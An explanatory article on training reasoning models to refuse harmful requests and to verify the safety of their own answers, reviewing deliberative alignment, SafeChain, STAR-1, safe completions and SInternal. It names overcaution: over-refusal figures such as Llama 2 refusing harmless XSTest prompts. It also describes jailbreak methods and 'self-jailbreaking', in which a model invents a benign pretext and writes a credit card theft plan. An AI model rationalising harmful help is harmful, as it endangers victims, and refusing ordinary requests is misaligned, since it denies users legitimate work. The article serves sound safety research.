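# Training reasoning models to check the safety of their own answers

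## How reasoning models are trained to refuse

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. OpenAI's o1, for example, "can produce a long chain of thought before responding to the user", according to its system card. Developers train these models, as they do other chatbots, to turn down requests for help with things like weapons or fraud. They do this mostly through refusal training, in which they show the model examples of refusals or reward it for refusing.

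Newer methods instead train the model to read a finished answer, judge whether it is safe, and explain why. Researchers hope that a model with this skill will also write safer answers, even under kinds of attack that its training didn't cover. These methods take most of their techniques from refusal training, and researchers evaluate them against it.

### What a safety rule applies to

We write $x$ for the user's prompt, $z$ for the reasoning trace and $y$ for the final answer. The trace is all the text the model writes before its final answer; some developers show it to users and others hide it. The model is a policy $\pi_\theta$, a probability distribution over text with parameters $\theta$. It samples a trace from $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ and then an answer from $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$.

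A safety specification $S$ is the set of written rules that say which content counts as unsafe. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a function $V(S, x, y)$ that equals 1 if $y$ is a safe answer to $x$ under these rules, and 0 if it is not. A polite refusal of a request for bomb-making instructions gets a 1, while an answer that gives those instructions in response to an innocent-looking chemistry question gets a 0. Much of the trouble with refusal training arises because a prompt on its own has no label.

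Nobody has $V$ in a form that a computer can run, so human reviewers or a guard model, which is a separate model trained to classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, have to stand in for it. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared four automatic judges with human labels on 272 responses from reasoning models. The best of the four was Llama-Guard, a guard model from Meta, which agreed with the human labels 88.2% of the time. A search for stock refusal phrases agreed 70.2% of the time.

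### Two ways to train

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a collection $D$ of example prompts, each with a trace and an answer that the developer would like to see. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make those traces and answers more probable, which means minimising the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z, y \mid x)\big].$$

This formula does not include $V$. Safety enters only through the choice of examples, so a model could in principle greatly reduce the loss just by learning which kinds of prompt are followed by an apology.

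In reinforcement learning the model writes its own traces and answers, and a judge scores them. Training raises the probability of whatever scored well. The quantity to maximise is the average reward,

$$J_{\text{RL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{prompt}},\;(z,y)\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big],$$

where $r$ is usually the output of a guard model or some other approximation to $V$. The trace $z$ earns no reward of its own here; it changes only because some traces lead to better-scoring answers. A model that refused everything would collect full marks for safety, so developers normally mix in harmless prompts and reward the model for answering them.

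### How the tests count failures

Attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get an answer judged unsafe, so lower is better. If a tester sends a model 200 harmful prompts and 30 of the answers are judged unsafe, the attack success rate is 15%. Over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. If the same model refuses 8 of 100 harmless prompts, its over-refusal rate is 8%. Either rate means little alone, because a model that refuses every prompt has an attack success rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%.

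The 15% also depends on the judge, and different judges can give very different figures. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight kinds of jailbreak (a prompt that disguises a harmful request so that the model complies) against three open models. Attacks in languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only looked for missing refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when it scored how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers read 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 were translations of the request back into English.

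Repeated tries also raise a user's chance of getting a harmful answer. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 90 tries succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{90}$, or about 60%. Studies of safety training mostly take one answer per prompt at the most deterministic setting, which makes comparisons clean but probably understates what a persistent user could get.

Four sets of test prompts come up repeatedly:

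- StrongREJECT has a little over 300 openly harmful requests. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built it with its own automatic judge, because earlier scoring methods made jailbreaks look more effective than human readers found them.
- WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), tests harmful requests in disguise. Language models wrote the prompts, using tactics that real users had tried on chatbots.
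- Fortress, by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *FORTRESS*, has 500 public adversarial prompts on national security and public safety. Experts wrote each one, along with a harmless twin and a grading sheet of four to seven yes-or-no questions.
- XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about killing a Python process, and adds 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

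### From plain refusals to written policy

The simplest refusal training sorts prompts into those a model should answer and those it should refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) illustrate the weakness of this approach with the company's reasoning model o3. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The other was worded slightly more suspiciously, and o3 refused it in one sentence. Since the details requested were the same, only a rule based on the prompt rather than the answer could have treated the two prompts differently.

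Over-refusal hints at the same thing. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of XSTest's safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. One of them asked where to buy a can of coke. Röttger and colleagues put this down to oversensitivity to particular words. A convenient name for the underlying failure is refusal memorisation: learning which prompts call for a refusal without learning what makes an answer harmful. (One pair of prompts and one pre-reasoning chatbot do not prove that refusal training always ends up there, but they show what it looks like when it does.)

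OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues, addressed the related problem that models had to infer safety rules from many labelled examples without seeing the rules themselves. Deliberative alignment teaches models the text of the rules directly. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has been trained to be helpful but has had no safety data. For each safety-related prompt, it adds the relevant policy text to the model's instructions and has the model reason and answer. A reward model with access to the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.

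OpenAI then deletes the policy text from the surviving examples and fine-tunes the model on them. Each example is now a prompt followed by a reasoning trace that discusses rules missing from the input, so the model has to store the rules in its parameters to make the trace probable. After fine-tuning, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, where the same reward model is given the policy text and scores the outputs.

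OpenAI reported that o1 gave fewer harmful answers to StrongREJECT jailbreaks and fewer needless refusals on XSTest than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time. Those models differed from o1 in far more than their safety training, so the comparison does not show how much the method itself contributed. In OpenAI's published sample, o1 reasons only about the prompt. It decodes a disguised request, recognises that the user wants help evading the police, recalls the policy and refuses.

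OpenAI used the method for o1 and o3, and others have since adopted it. For instance, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) tries to improve safety further at inference time by attributing unsafe behaviour to the base model.

### SafeChain and STAR-1

OpenAI's training data was private, so academic groups built open datasets in 2025. The two main datasets targeted the small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled from R1, its large reasoning model. These models reasoned well but had little safety training, so they were well suited to testing.

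For SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, half harmful and half harmless, and had a 70-billion-parameter R1 model answer each one five times. They kept a prompt only if Llama-Guard judged all five responses safe, then picked one of the five at random. This left 40,000 examples with full reasoning traces. The filter also discards every prompt that drew even one unsafe response from the R1 model, and those are presumably the instructive ones.

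Fine-tuning on SafeChain improved safety modestly. For the 7-billion-parameter model, attack success fell from 63.6% to 46.6% on StrongREJECT and from 50.4% to 38.8% on WildJailbreak. Fine-tuning on the same prompts with safe answers from GPT-3.5 lowered attack success much further, to 4.8% and 3.2%, but it also cut the model's score on one coding test from 39.3% to 14.5%. SafeChain did not reduce that score. Llama-Guard both selected the training data and graded the results, so any systematic errors it makes would go unnoticed.

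In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) used a much smaller dataset and selected examples more strictly. They pooled about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o assigned each instruction to one or more of eight categories of harm, each with its own written policy. R1 then used the instruction and the policy to write a reasoning trace and an answer, much as in deliberative alignment. GPT-4o scored the output for safety, use of the relevant rules and sound reasoning, and the researchers kept only the 2,368 examples with full marks on all three. Finally, they cut the set to 1,000 examples, balancing sources and categories.

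Averaged over four safety benchmarks, STAR-1 took the 7-billion-parameter model's attack success rate from 54.6% to 6.7%. Full SafeChain got it to 29.4%. Stripping the traces from STAR-1 and training on the bare answers raised the figure to 20.8%, so the reasoning was doing some of the work. (Ordinary chat models without traces of their own showed the opposite pattern and did better on the bare answers.)

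All 1,000 prompts are harmful, however, and the trained models began to refuse harmless ones. Wang and colleagues added 915 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Across two models, the rate of proper answers on XSTest rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, but the average attack success rate also rose, from 6.0% to 9.7%.

Both datasets have since become standard baselines, but their reported results vary between laboratories. On StrongREJECT, with the same 7-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues found that training on SafeChain cut attack success from 63.9% to 35.1%, while Zhang and colleagues found a drop from 50.2% to only 48.9%. The two teams used different training settings and got different scores even for the model before that training. A ten-point gap between two methods is therefore much more meaningful when the same team measured both.

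### Rewarding a safe answer

In August 2025 OpenAI moved away from the two bins. Safe completions, the method that Yuan and colleagues introduced with GPT-5, keep the overall structure of deliberative alignment but change what earns a reward. During fine-tuning the model learns three responses where it used to have two: answer directly, give only general guidance that stays within the rules, or decline and suggest an alternative. During reinforcement learning, one reward model gives the answer a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, with severe violations at 0. Another gives a helpfulness score $h$ on the same scale, and the reward is the product:

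$$r = h \cdot s.$$

With invented numbers for a borderline question, a full set of dangerous instructions might have $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0$, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might have $h = 0.2$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.2. A safe general overview with pointers to proper sources might have $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$, for the highest reward of the three, 0.6. A reward for correct refusals would not have credited the overview. When a user states a clear intent to do harm, the policy still calls for a refusal.

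Yuan and colleagues tested this on two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. Comparisons of o3 with GPT-5 showed a similar pattern, though those two models differ in many other ways. *ALTSTEER* (2026) continues in this direction by trying to make refusals explanatory and constructive, without changing which requests the model refuses.

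### Who does the judging

Safe-completion training shifts the focus from the prompt to the answer, and a GPT-5 reasoning trace may well cover what would be dangerous to say. But reward models judge the answers, and the model in training receives only a single number for each one. It never has to say whether a finished answer breaks a rule and explain why, and it could earn high rewards without being able to do so.

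Having a model examine its own output is an older idea. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and revises it. The developer then fine-tunes a model on the revised answers without the criticism. Self-REFINE, another early method, has a model criticise and redraft its work while answering, using prompts that set the steps in advance. OpenAI pointed out that such a model has not been trained in the safety rules it would need to apply. Self-Guard (2023) came closer to the newer methods by training a model to end each reply with a tag, harmful or harmless, for a filter to read.

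Verification training teaches the model to judge whether an answer is safe. The model receives the specification $S$, a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, and the fine-tuning loss is computed on a critique, which gives the reasons, and a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". SInternal, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses only this kind of fine-tuning.

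## Whether models that refuse can recognise unsafe answers

Verification training is only worthwhile if refusal training leaves something out. Zhang and colleagues argue that it does, because a model can learn to refuse without learning to tell a safe answer from an unsafe one. Other researchers think the models can already recognise harm, but that something goes wrong between recognising it and answering. The two sides' experiments mostly measure different things.

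### Asking a model to label answers

Zhang and colleagues had each of DeepSeek's distilled models answer jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak before any safety training. Llama-Guard labelled every answer safe or unsafe. The researchers then gave the model the safety rules, a prompt and one of these answers, and asked whether the answer was safe. They repeated the test with the same answers after fine-tuning the model on STAR-1, and again after reinforcement learning with a safety reward.

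Attacks succeeded less often after each stage of training, but the models did not reliably get better at labelling answers as safe or unsafe. The 8-billion-parameter model got steadily worse at it, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score stayed close to that of random guessing.

In a later round, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, supplied the labels. This round also included SInternal, which learns from written safety checks of the model's own answers. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ (the share of flagged answers that really are unsafe) with recall $R$ (the share of unsafe answers that the model flags):

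$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

| Labeller | 7B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Random" | 62.4 | 63.8 | 60.4 |
| Before safety training | 48.4 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| After STAR-1 | 32.2 | 59.3 | 53.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 54.7 | 64.7 | 73.4 |
| After SInternal | 85.9 | 89.0 | 89.3 |

STAR-1 lowered the scores of all three models by 12 to 17 points. Reinforcement learning raised two of the scores slightly and lowered the third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safe behaviour does not naturally lead to safety understanding, and that SInternal supplies that understanding.

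### A measure that rewards saying "unsafe"

F1 depends heavily on how many of the answers are unsafe. Suppose 80 out of 100 are unsafe, and each one is flagged or not on a coin flip. On average this flags 50 answers, 40 of them unsafe, which gives 80% precision, 50% recall and an F1 of about 62. A rule that flags every answer as unsafe, regardless of what it says, has 80% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 89.

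The published scores allow a rough check on how much this matters, though the paper does not include the calculation. If a share $u$ of the answers is unsafe, labelling them by fair coin flips gives $F_1 = u/(u+0.5)$. If the "Random" row was produced this way, $u$ is about 83%, 88% and 76% for the three models. Labelling every answer "unsafe" would then give $F_1 = 2u/(1+u)$, or about 91, 94 and 87. This is higher than SInternal's score on the two smaller models and about three points lower on the largest.

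The row may not come from a fair coin, though. If the guesser labelled answers "unsafe" at the rate $u$ at which they were unsafe, its F1 would equal $u$, and the unsafe shares would be 62%, 64% and 60%. Labelling every answer "unsafe" would then score about 77, 78 and 75, and SInternal would score 9 to 14 points higher. Under either assumption, every other labeller in the table scores lower than one that labels everything unsafe.

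So the high scores don't establish that SInternal understands safety. There is some reason to think it learned more than a habit of saying "unsafe", because its training data for harmful prompts pairs each unsafe answer with a safe one, which that habit would misjudge. But Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote the checks that SInternal learned from, so the table partly measures how well SInternal agrees with the model that trained it. The other models weren't trained on those checks.

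The low scores are also ambiguous. An F1 of 32.2 means the 7-billion-parameter STAR-1 model caught only about a fifth of the unsafe answers, assuming its flags were at least as accurate as chance. The model may have been unable to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, or it may have ranked them sensibly but used too high a threshold for "unsafe". It may also have declined to rate some harmful exchanges. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe answers caught and the share of safe answers passed, would help because random guessing and giving every answer the same verdict both score 50%.

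The F1 scores also depend on how strict the labels are. Llama-Guard flagged 56%, 48% and 44% of the untrained models' WildJailbreak answers as unsafe, far below the 83%, 88% and 76% that the fair-coin reading implies for Claude. If Claude was that strict about similar answers, Llama-Guard could have scored at most about 81, 71 and 74 on this test, even if Claude also labelled every answer it flagged as unsafe. The untrained 8- and 14-billion-parameter models scored 71.6 and 71.1. A dedicated guard model presumably has some grasp of safety, so an F1 in the low seventies is weak evidence that a reasoning model has none.

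These caveats don't explain the drop after STAR-1, since each model labelled the same answers before and after training. STAR-1 made the models refuse more harmful requests but also label more unsafe answers as safe. Refusal memorisation would explain this odd combination.

### Refusals that do not carry over

Tests with unfamiliar attacks give better evidence that models memorise refusals. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models, which write no reasoning trace, on 5,000 harmful requests with short refusals and 30,000 harmless requests with helpful answers. The 8-billion-parameter model then gave unsafe answers to 3.5% of openly harmful requests. For four kinds of attack absent from its training, it gave unsafe answers 45.5%, 58%, 50% and 92% of the time.

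Neither a larger model nor more data solved the problem. The 70-billion-parameter model had a rate of 1.5% on open requests and between 40% and 94.5% on the unfamiliar attacks. The 8-billion-parameter model did worse on three of the four attacks than a version trained on less data (800 harmful requests and 2,500 harmless ones).

Wang and colleagues also looked at the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The activations for openly harmful requests formed a group well apart from those for harmless requests, while the activations for disguised requests overlapped with the harmless group. A model that had learned what harmful requests usually look like would produce this pattern.

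Even so, they concluded that the model had the knowledge it needed. They sampled many answers to each prompt and counted an attack as failed if at least one answer was safe. With 64 samples, the four rates fell to 5%, 16.5%, 20% and 32%. This test is very generous, because a model that answers safely just 5% of the time would pass it on about 96% of prompts. Also, Llama-Guard, rather than the model, identified the safe answers.

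Reasoning models trained on policy text have a similar weakness. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model after STAR-1 training. All of the model's responses were safe when the harmful request appeared whole, but 45% were unsafe when the model had to work out the harmful aim from scattered fragments. SafePath, which trains the model to begin its trace with a short safety cue, also led to safe responses to all the whole requests, but 18% of responses to the fragmented ones were unsafe.

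A model that has learned to refuse based on surface features should also make mistakes on harmless prompts. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a STAR-1 model that refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed". This is only one case, but it resembles the errors that older chatbots made on XSTest. The paper concludes that reasoning models can already assess harmful intent well enough and that training should get them to use that ability, which is closer to the rival view.

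### Recognising harm and helping anyway

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) studied nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had built them by training safety-tuned chat models on harmless mathematics, science or code data. The original chat models gave harmful answers to under 5% of StrongREJECT's requests, while the reasoning models did so for 60% to 95%.

The traces often contained an argument for complying. When asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details, one model generated reasoning that this was a serious crime but that the user might be a security professional testing defences, although the user had said nothing to suggest this. It then wrote the plan. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. They used GPT-5 to detect it, with 93.9% precision and 93.0% recall on 250 traces that they had annotated by hand. Self-jailbreaking appeared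 in between 20% and 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model, so it doesn't explain many of the failures.

In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. This is not very surprising, because the instructions to GPT-5 defined self-jailbreaking as rationalisation by a model that clearly understands the harm. In a separate test, three of the reasoning models labelled StrongREJECT prompts "unsafe" with 95–99% accuracy. But all of those prompts are harmful, so a model that labelled everything "unsafe" would have scored 100%. The F1 scores above have the same weakness. The test also had the models judge prompts rather than answers.

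Yong and Bach's intervention experiments are more informative. They found two directions in the activations of the 7-billion-parameter model s1.1, one associated with compliance and the other with judging a request harmful. In 102 hand-annotated cases, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. When they had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained a rationalisation, both scores barely moved. Pushing the activations back towards perceived harm just after the rationalisation made the model refuse more often.

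In these results, the model at first registers that a request is harmful, but its own reasoning weakens that signal before it answers. This complicates the idea that the model knows the request is harmful and helps anyway. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), a separate analysis, also reports that models first recognise harmful intent and later override that judgement.

How often a model helps despite recognising a harm also depends on the subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) counted cases in which an open-weight model correctly identified a harm and still gave substantial guidance. The share was 4% for trafficking and 79% for surveillance.

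### A refusal signal that falls just before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell refusals of harmful requests from ordinary replies to harmless ones. With only 256 training examples, the probe exceeded 95% accuracy on held-out data. They then ran it at every position in the reasoning traces of models responding to harmful requests, and called its output the refusal score.

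In poorly aligned models, including the DeepSeek ones, the score climbed early in the trace and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models. The score then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, where the model closes its reasoning and turns to the answer. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Well-aligned models showed little or no cliff.

They traced the drop to attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one position in the text to another. A small number of heads strongly lowered the refusal score at the cliff. Switching off 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that removing heads can damage other abilities, so they also tried fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the largest drops:

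| Test | Model | Before | 700 examples | All 40,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 7B | 31.2% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 8B | 32.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| WildJailbreak | 7B | 38.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 8B | 19.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% |

The figures are attack success rates, and JailbreakBench consists of openly harmful requests. Yin and colleagues take the small number of examples as a sign that the models already had the ability and only needed a repair. But the 700 examples came from WildJailbreak's own training set, so a model could have got much the same results by memorising when to refuse that kind of prompt.

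The probe has a problem as well. All its examples of refusal concerned harmful requests and all its other examples concerned harmless ones, so it may respond to harmful subject matter as much as to an intention to refuse. A high score in the middle of a trace could mean only that the model is writing about something dangerous. (The experiment with attention heads suggests that the probe picks up something relevant to refusal, since changing what it pointed to changed the answers.)

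Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, place the decision to refuse or comply much earlier. They trained probes on the first token of the reasoning trace in four open models to predict whether the model would eventually refuse each prompt. The probes' AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. This is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliant response, so 0.5 is chance. The researchers also cut traces off after the first 20% and had the model finish several times from the same point. These completions mostly had the same outcome, and did so more often when the cut was later.

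If the outcome is usually settled that early, the late drop can't be the point where the model's decision changes, at least in these four models. Two of them belong to the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, in which Yin and colleagues saw little or no cliff, so the two studies may be describing different kinds of model. Both studies found that models can refuse more often when they reason less. Cutting the reasoning short made the poorly aligned models refuse more often, and Ri and colleagues found that turning reasoning on made three of their four models more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests.

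### Telling the model that a request is harmful

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, start from the rival hypothesis that a model that complies with harmful requests still has the knowledge to identify harm. They insert an instruction before each harmful prompt, stating that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. The model writes its own reasoning trace and refusal, and Llama-Guard filters out unsafe results. The model answers harmless prompts normally. The researchers then remove the instruction and fine-tune the model on what it wrote, so none of the reasoning comes from a stronger model.

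On Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, harmful responses fell from 38.4% to 7.4% on WildJailbreak and from 35.1% to 9.1% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%. When Lee and colleagues left out the inserted instruction and relied on SafeChain's filter instead, the model was no safer overall than before.

The DeepSeek models improved less. Their harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak fell from 53.2% to 35.4% at 7 billion parameters and from 49.7% to 21.2% at 8 billion. STAR-1 did better on the 8-billion-parameter model, with 17.6% on WildJailbreak and 3.5% on StrongREJECT, compared with ThinkSafe's 21.2% and 26.5%. But the model trained with STAR-1 also refused 12% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 1.6% for ThinkSafe. Lee and colleagues say that their method relies on safety knowledge from earlier training.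 The DeepSeek models had little safety training, which may be why they gained less.

The traces themselves helped the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Removing them from the refusals, while keeping them for harmless prompts, raised its average failure rate from 29.5% to 44.4%. The smallest Qwen3 model's rate fell slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%. The averages cover three tests of harmful requests and XSTest.

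ThinkSafe shows that many models can write a usable explanation of why a request is harmful when an inserted instruction tells them that it is. This is less demanding than recognising the harm unaided, because the model only has to supply the reasoning. Llama-Guard, rather than the model itself, judges whether the answer is safe.

### Where the two views conflict

Much of the evidence for the rival view also supports Zhang and colleagues' description of refusal training. Yong and Bach added just 50 STAR-1 examples to the training of s1.1 and got refusal rates above 95%, but about 37% of the safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking in the trace. The model still made excuses for harmful requests, but its lower compliance score showed that it acted on them less. Ri and colleagues similarly found that several published safety-training methods mostly made models refuse more of everything,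 without making their reasoning more likely to change the outcome. Both views are therefore compatible with the claim that refusal training changes a model's behaviour more than its judgement. They are also compatible with the claim that reasoning models often recognise an openly harmful request.

The studies disagree about whether models lack the ability to judge an answer or have it but don't use it. The competing evidence does little to settle this, because nearly all of it concerns requests rather than answers. Noticing that a user wants to steal credit card details is much easier than noticing that a long, polite reply to a chemistry question contains one dangerous step. Zhang and colleagues did test answers, but their measure cannot separate poor judgement from a reluctance to say "unsafe".

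SInternal's success doesn't show whether models that refuse could already recognise unsafe answers either. Its roughly 6,000 training examples might have taught the model a new skill or brought out one it already had. Testing on unfamiliar attacks could help distinguish these explanations. If a model has the ability but doesn't use it, a few hundred well-chosen refusals should protect it against attacks unlike any in its training, whereas if it lacks the ability, they should protect it mainly against attacks that resemble the examples. The 700-example repair doesn't provide this test, because its disguised test prompts came from the same collection as its training prompts.

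A more direct test would use pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, so that a model could not label both correctly from the topic alone or by always giving the same verdict. Researchers could ask a refusal-trained model to judge each answer, and also train a probe on its activations to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones. If the probe succeeded on new prompts where the model's verdicts were wrong, the model would have the relevant information but not be using it. If both failed, Zhang and colleagues' account would look much stronger.

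## Training a model to judge the safety of its own answers

SInternal trains a model on safety checks of its own answers. The model answers a few thousand prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 checks the answers against written safety rules, and fine-tuning teaches the model to write checks like Claude's. Zhang and colleagues did this separately for DeepSeek's distilled models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

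### From eight answers to two examples

The researchers drew 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts at random from WildJailbreak. They added all of STAR-1's prompts, 1,000 harmful and 915 harmless. The model wrote a reasoning trace and an answer to every prompt eight times.

Claude then received the prompt, one answer and the safety specification, but not the trace. It had to decide whether the prompt had misled the model that wrote the answer, and whether the answer could cause real-world harm if someone acted on it. The instructions briefly listed eleven kinds of concern, such as privacy and election misinformation. Claude had to write a short critique and end it with a fixed sentence giving the verdict.

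Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, give an example of an unsafe prompt that is harmless to print: a request for a link to a free copy of The Witcher 3, a commercial video game. Intellectual property misuse is one of SInternal's eleven concerns. Suppose a model answers this request eight times. Five answers decline and suggest waiting for a sale, and three name sites with pirated copies. Claude labels the five safe and the three unsafe, and the researchers keep one of each. With invented wording, the two training examples would look like this:

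| Part | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input: rules | The eleven concerns | The eleven concerns |
| Input: prompt | Request for a free copy | Request for a free copy |
| Input: answer | "It isn't free, but shops often discount it." | "This site has a cracked version." |
| Target: critique | "The user wants an unlicensed copy. The response gives no source for one and points to legal shops." | "The response sends the user to an unlicensed copy, which helps them infringe copyright." |
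| Target: verdict | "Therefore, the response is safe." | "Therefore, the response is unsafe." |

Because the two examples share a prompt, the model has to read the answers to get both verdicts right.

If all eight answers had declined, the researchers would have dropped the prompt, because there would be no unsafe answer to pair with a safe one. They would also have dropped it if all eight had pointed to pirated copies. If each answer has an independent probability $p$ of being unsafe, the prompt survives with probability

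$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

This falls from 99% when $p$ is 0.5 to 57% when $p$ is 0.9 and 34% when it is 0.95. The filter therefore removes many of the requests the model handles worst, along with those it already handles well.

Harmless prompts, such as a question about when the game usually goes on sale, don't need a pair, so the researchers kept one check for each. The verdict was presumably "safe" in nearly every case.

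### What the model learns to write

Let $c$ be a critique followed by its verdict, and $D_{\text{ver}}$ the collection of prompts, answers and checks. The loss is

$$L_{\text{SInternal}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,c)\sim D_{\text{ver}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid S, x, y)\big].$$

In ordinary safety fine-tuning, the model learns to produce both the trace $z$ and the answer $y$. Here $y$ is to the right of the bar, as text that the model reads, so the loss doesn't reward the model for writing either the safe or the unsafe answer in a pair. Many of the safe answers are presumably refusals, so the model reads many refusals along with Claude's approval of them, but the target it learns to produce is always a check.

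The training objective also conditions on the specification $S$. Unlike in deliberative alignment, the model sees the rules throughout fine-tuning, so it has to learn to apply them but not to memorise them. When a user later sends a prompt, the model gets neither the rules nor an instruction to check anything. Any gain in safety therefore has to come indirectly, through changes to the parameters that the model uses for both checking and answering.

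The training is light. Zhang and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small added matrices, and then merged these matrices into the model. They made two passes over about 6,000 examples in batches of 64, for a total of roughly 190 updates.

Training on critiques alone has a precedent in mathematics. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) took 50,000 questions with existing answers, many of them wrong, and had GPT-4o critique each answer. They then trained models to produce the critiques rather than solutions, using the same form of loss but no specification. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 37.8% to 57.1%.

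### A count that leaves no room for the filter

Zhang and colleagues report about 6,000 training examples. Two checks for each of 2,000 harmful prompts and one for each of 1,915 harmless prompts make at most

$$2 \times 2{,}000 + 1{,}915 = 5{,}915.$$

Reaching this number would require the filter to keep every harmful prompt, which is unlikely. Jiang and colleagues had sampled five responses to each prompt from the same three models, using small sets of harmful prompts. All five responses were safe for 15% to 27% of the StrongREJECT prompts and 28% to 42% of the WildJailbreak prompts, depending on the model.

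Three more tries would produce an unsafe answer to some of these prompts, but probably not to most. The 7-billion-parameter model's responses to StrongREJECT were safe 35% of the time. If all prompts had been equally difficult, the model would have given five safe responses in a row to about 0.5% of them, rather than the 15% that Jiang and colleagues observed. So the model must refuse some prompts almost every time, and SInternal's filter would drop those, along with any that the model always complies with.

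Losing 15% of the harmful prompts would leave 5,315 examples, and losing 40% would leave 4,315. These are rough estimates, since the prompts were different and Llama-Guard, not Claude, did the labelling. The paper also gives one figure for all three models, although each would have lost different prompts. The 6,000 may be a count from before filtering, or the researchers may have kept sampling until they had both kinds of answer.

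"Safe" was probably the more common verdict in the training data. About a third of the verdicts would be "unsafe" if all the harmful prompts remained, and fewer if some didn't. The data therefore didn't push the models toward calling everything unsafe, which makes it slightly less likely that SInternal's high F1 scores come from doing so.

### Removing parts of the method

Zhang and colleagues retrained the models with parts of the method changed or removed. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, with Llama-Guard as the judge.

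| Model | Training data | StrongREJECT | Fortress | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Checks of its own answers | 7.0 | 22.6 | 21.6 |
| 7B | Checks of the 8B model's answers | 9.6 | 27.4 | 27.6 |
| 8B | Checks of its own answers | 1.6 | 18.6 | 13.6 |
| 8B | Checks of the 7B model's answers | 3.8 | 20.4 | 19.6 |
| 14B | Full method | 0.6 | 19.2 | 6.8 |
| 14B | No critiques | 2.9 | 46.8 | 22.4 |
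| 14B | No verdicts | 7.3 | 18.8 | 7.6 |

Swapping the training sets of the two smaller models made both of them less safe. For the 8-billion-parameter model, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 13.6% to 19.6%, or 15 more of the 250 test prompts. A gap of that size from a single training run isn't conclusive, but training on a model's own answers gave the better result in all six comparisons. Zhang and colleagues argue that these answers teach a model about the mistakes it tends to make. However, the swap also changed which prompts were in the training set, because each model's answers were filtered separately.

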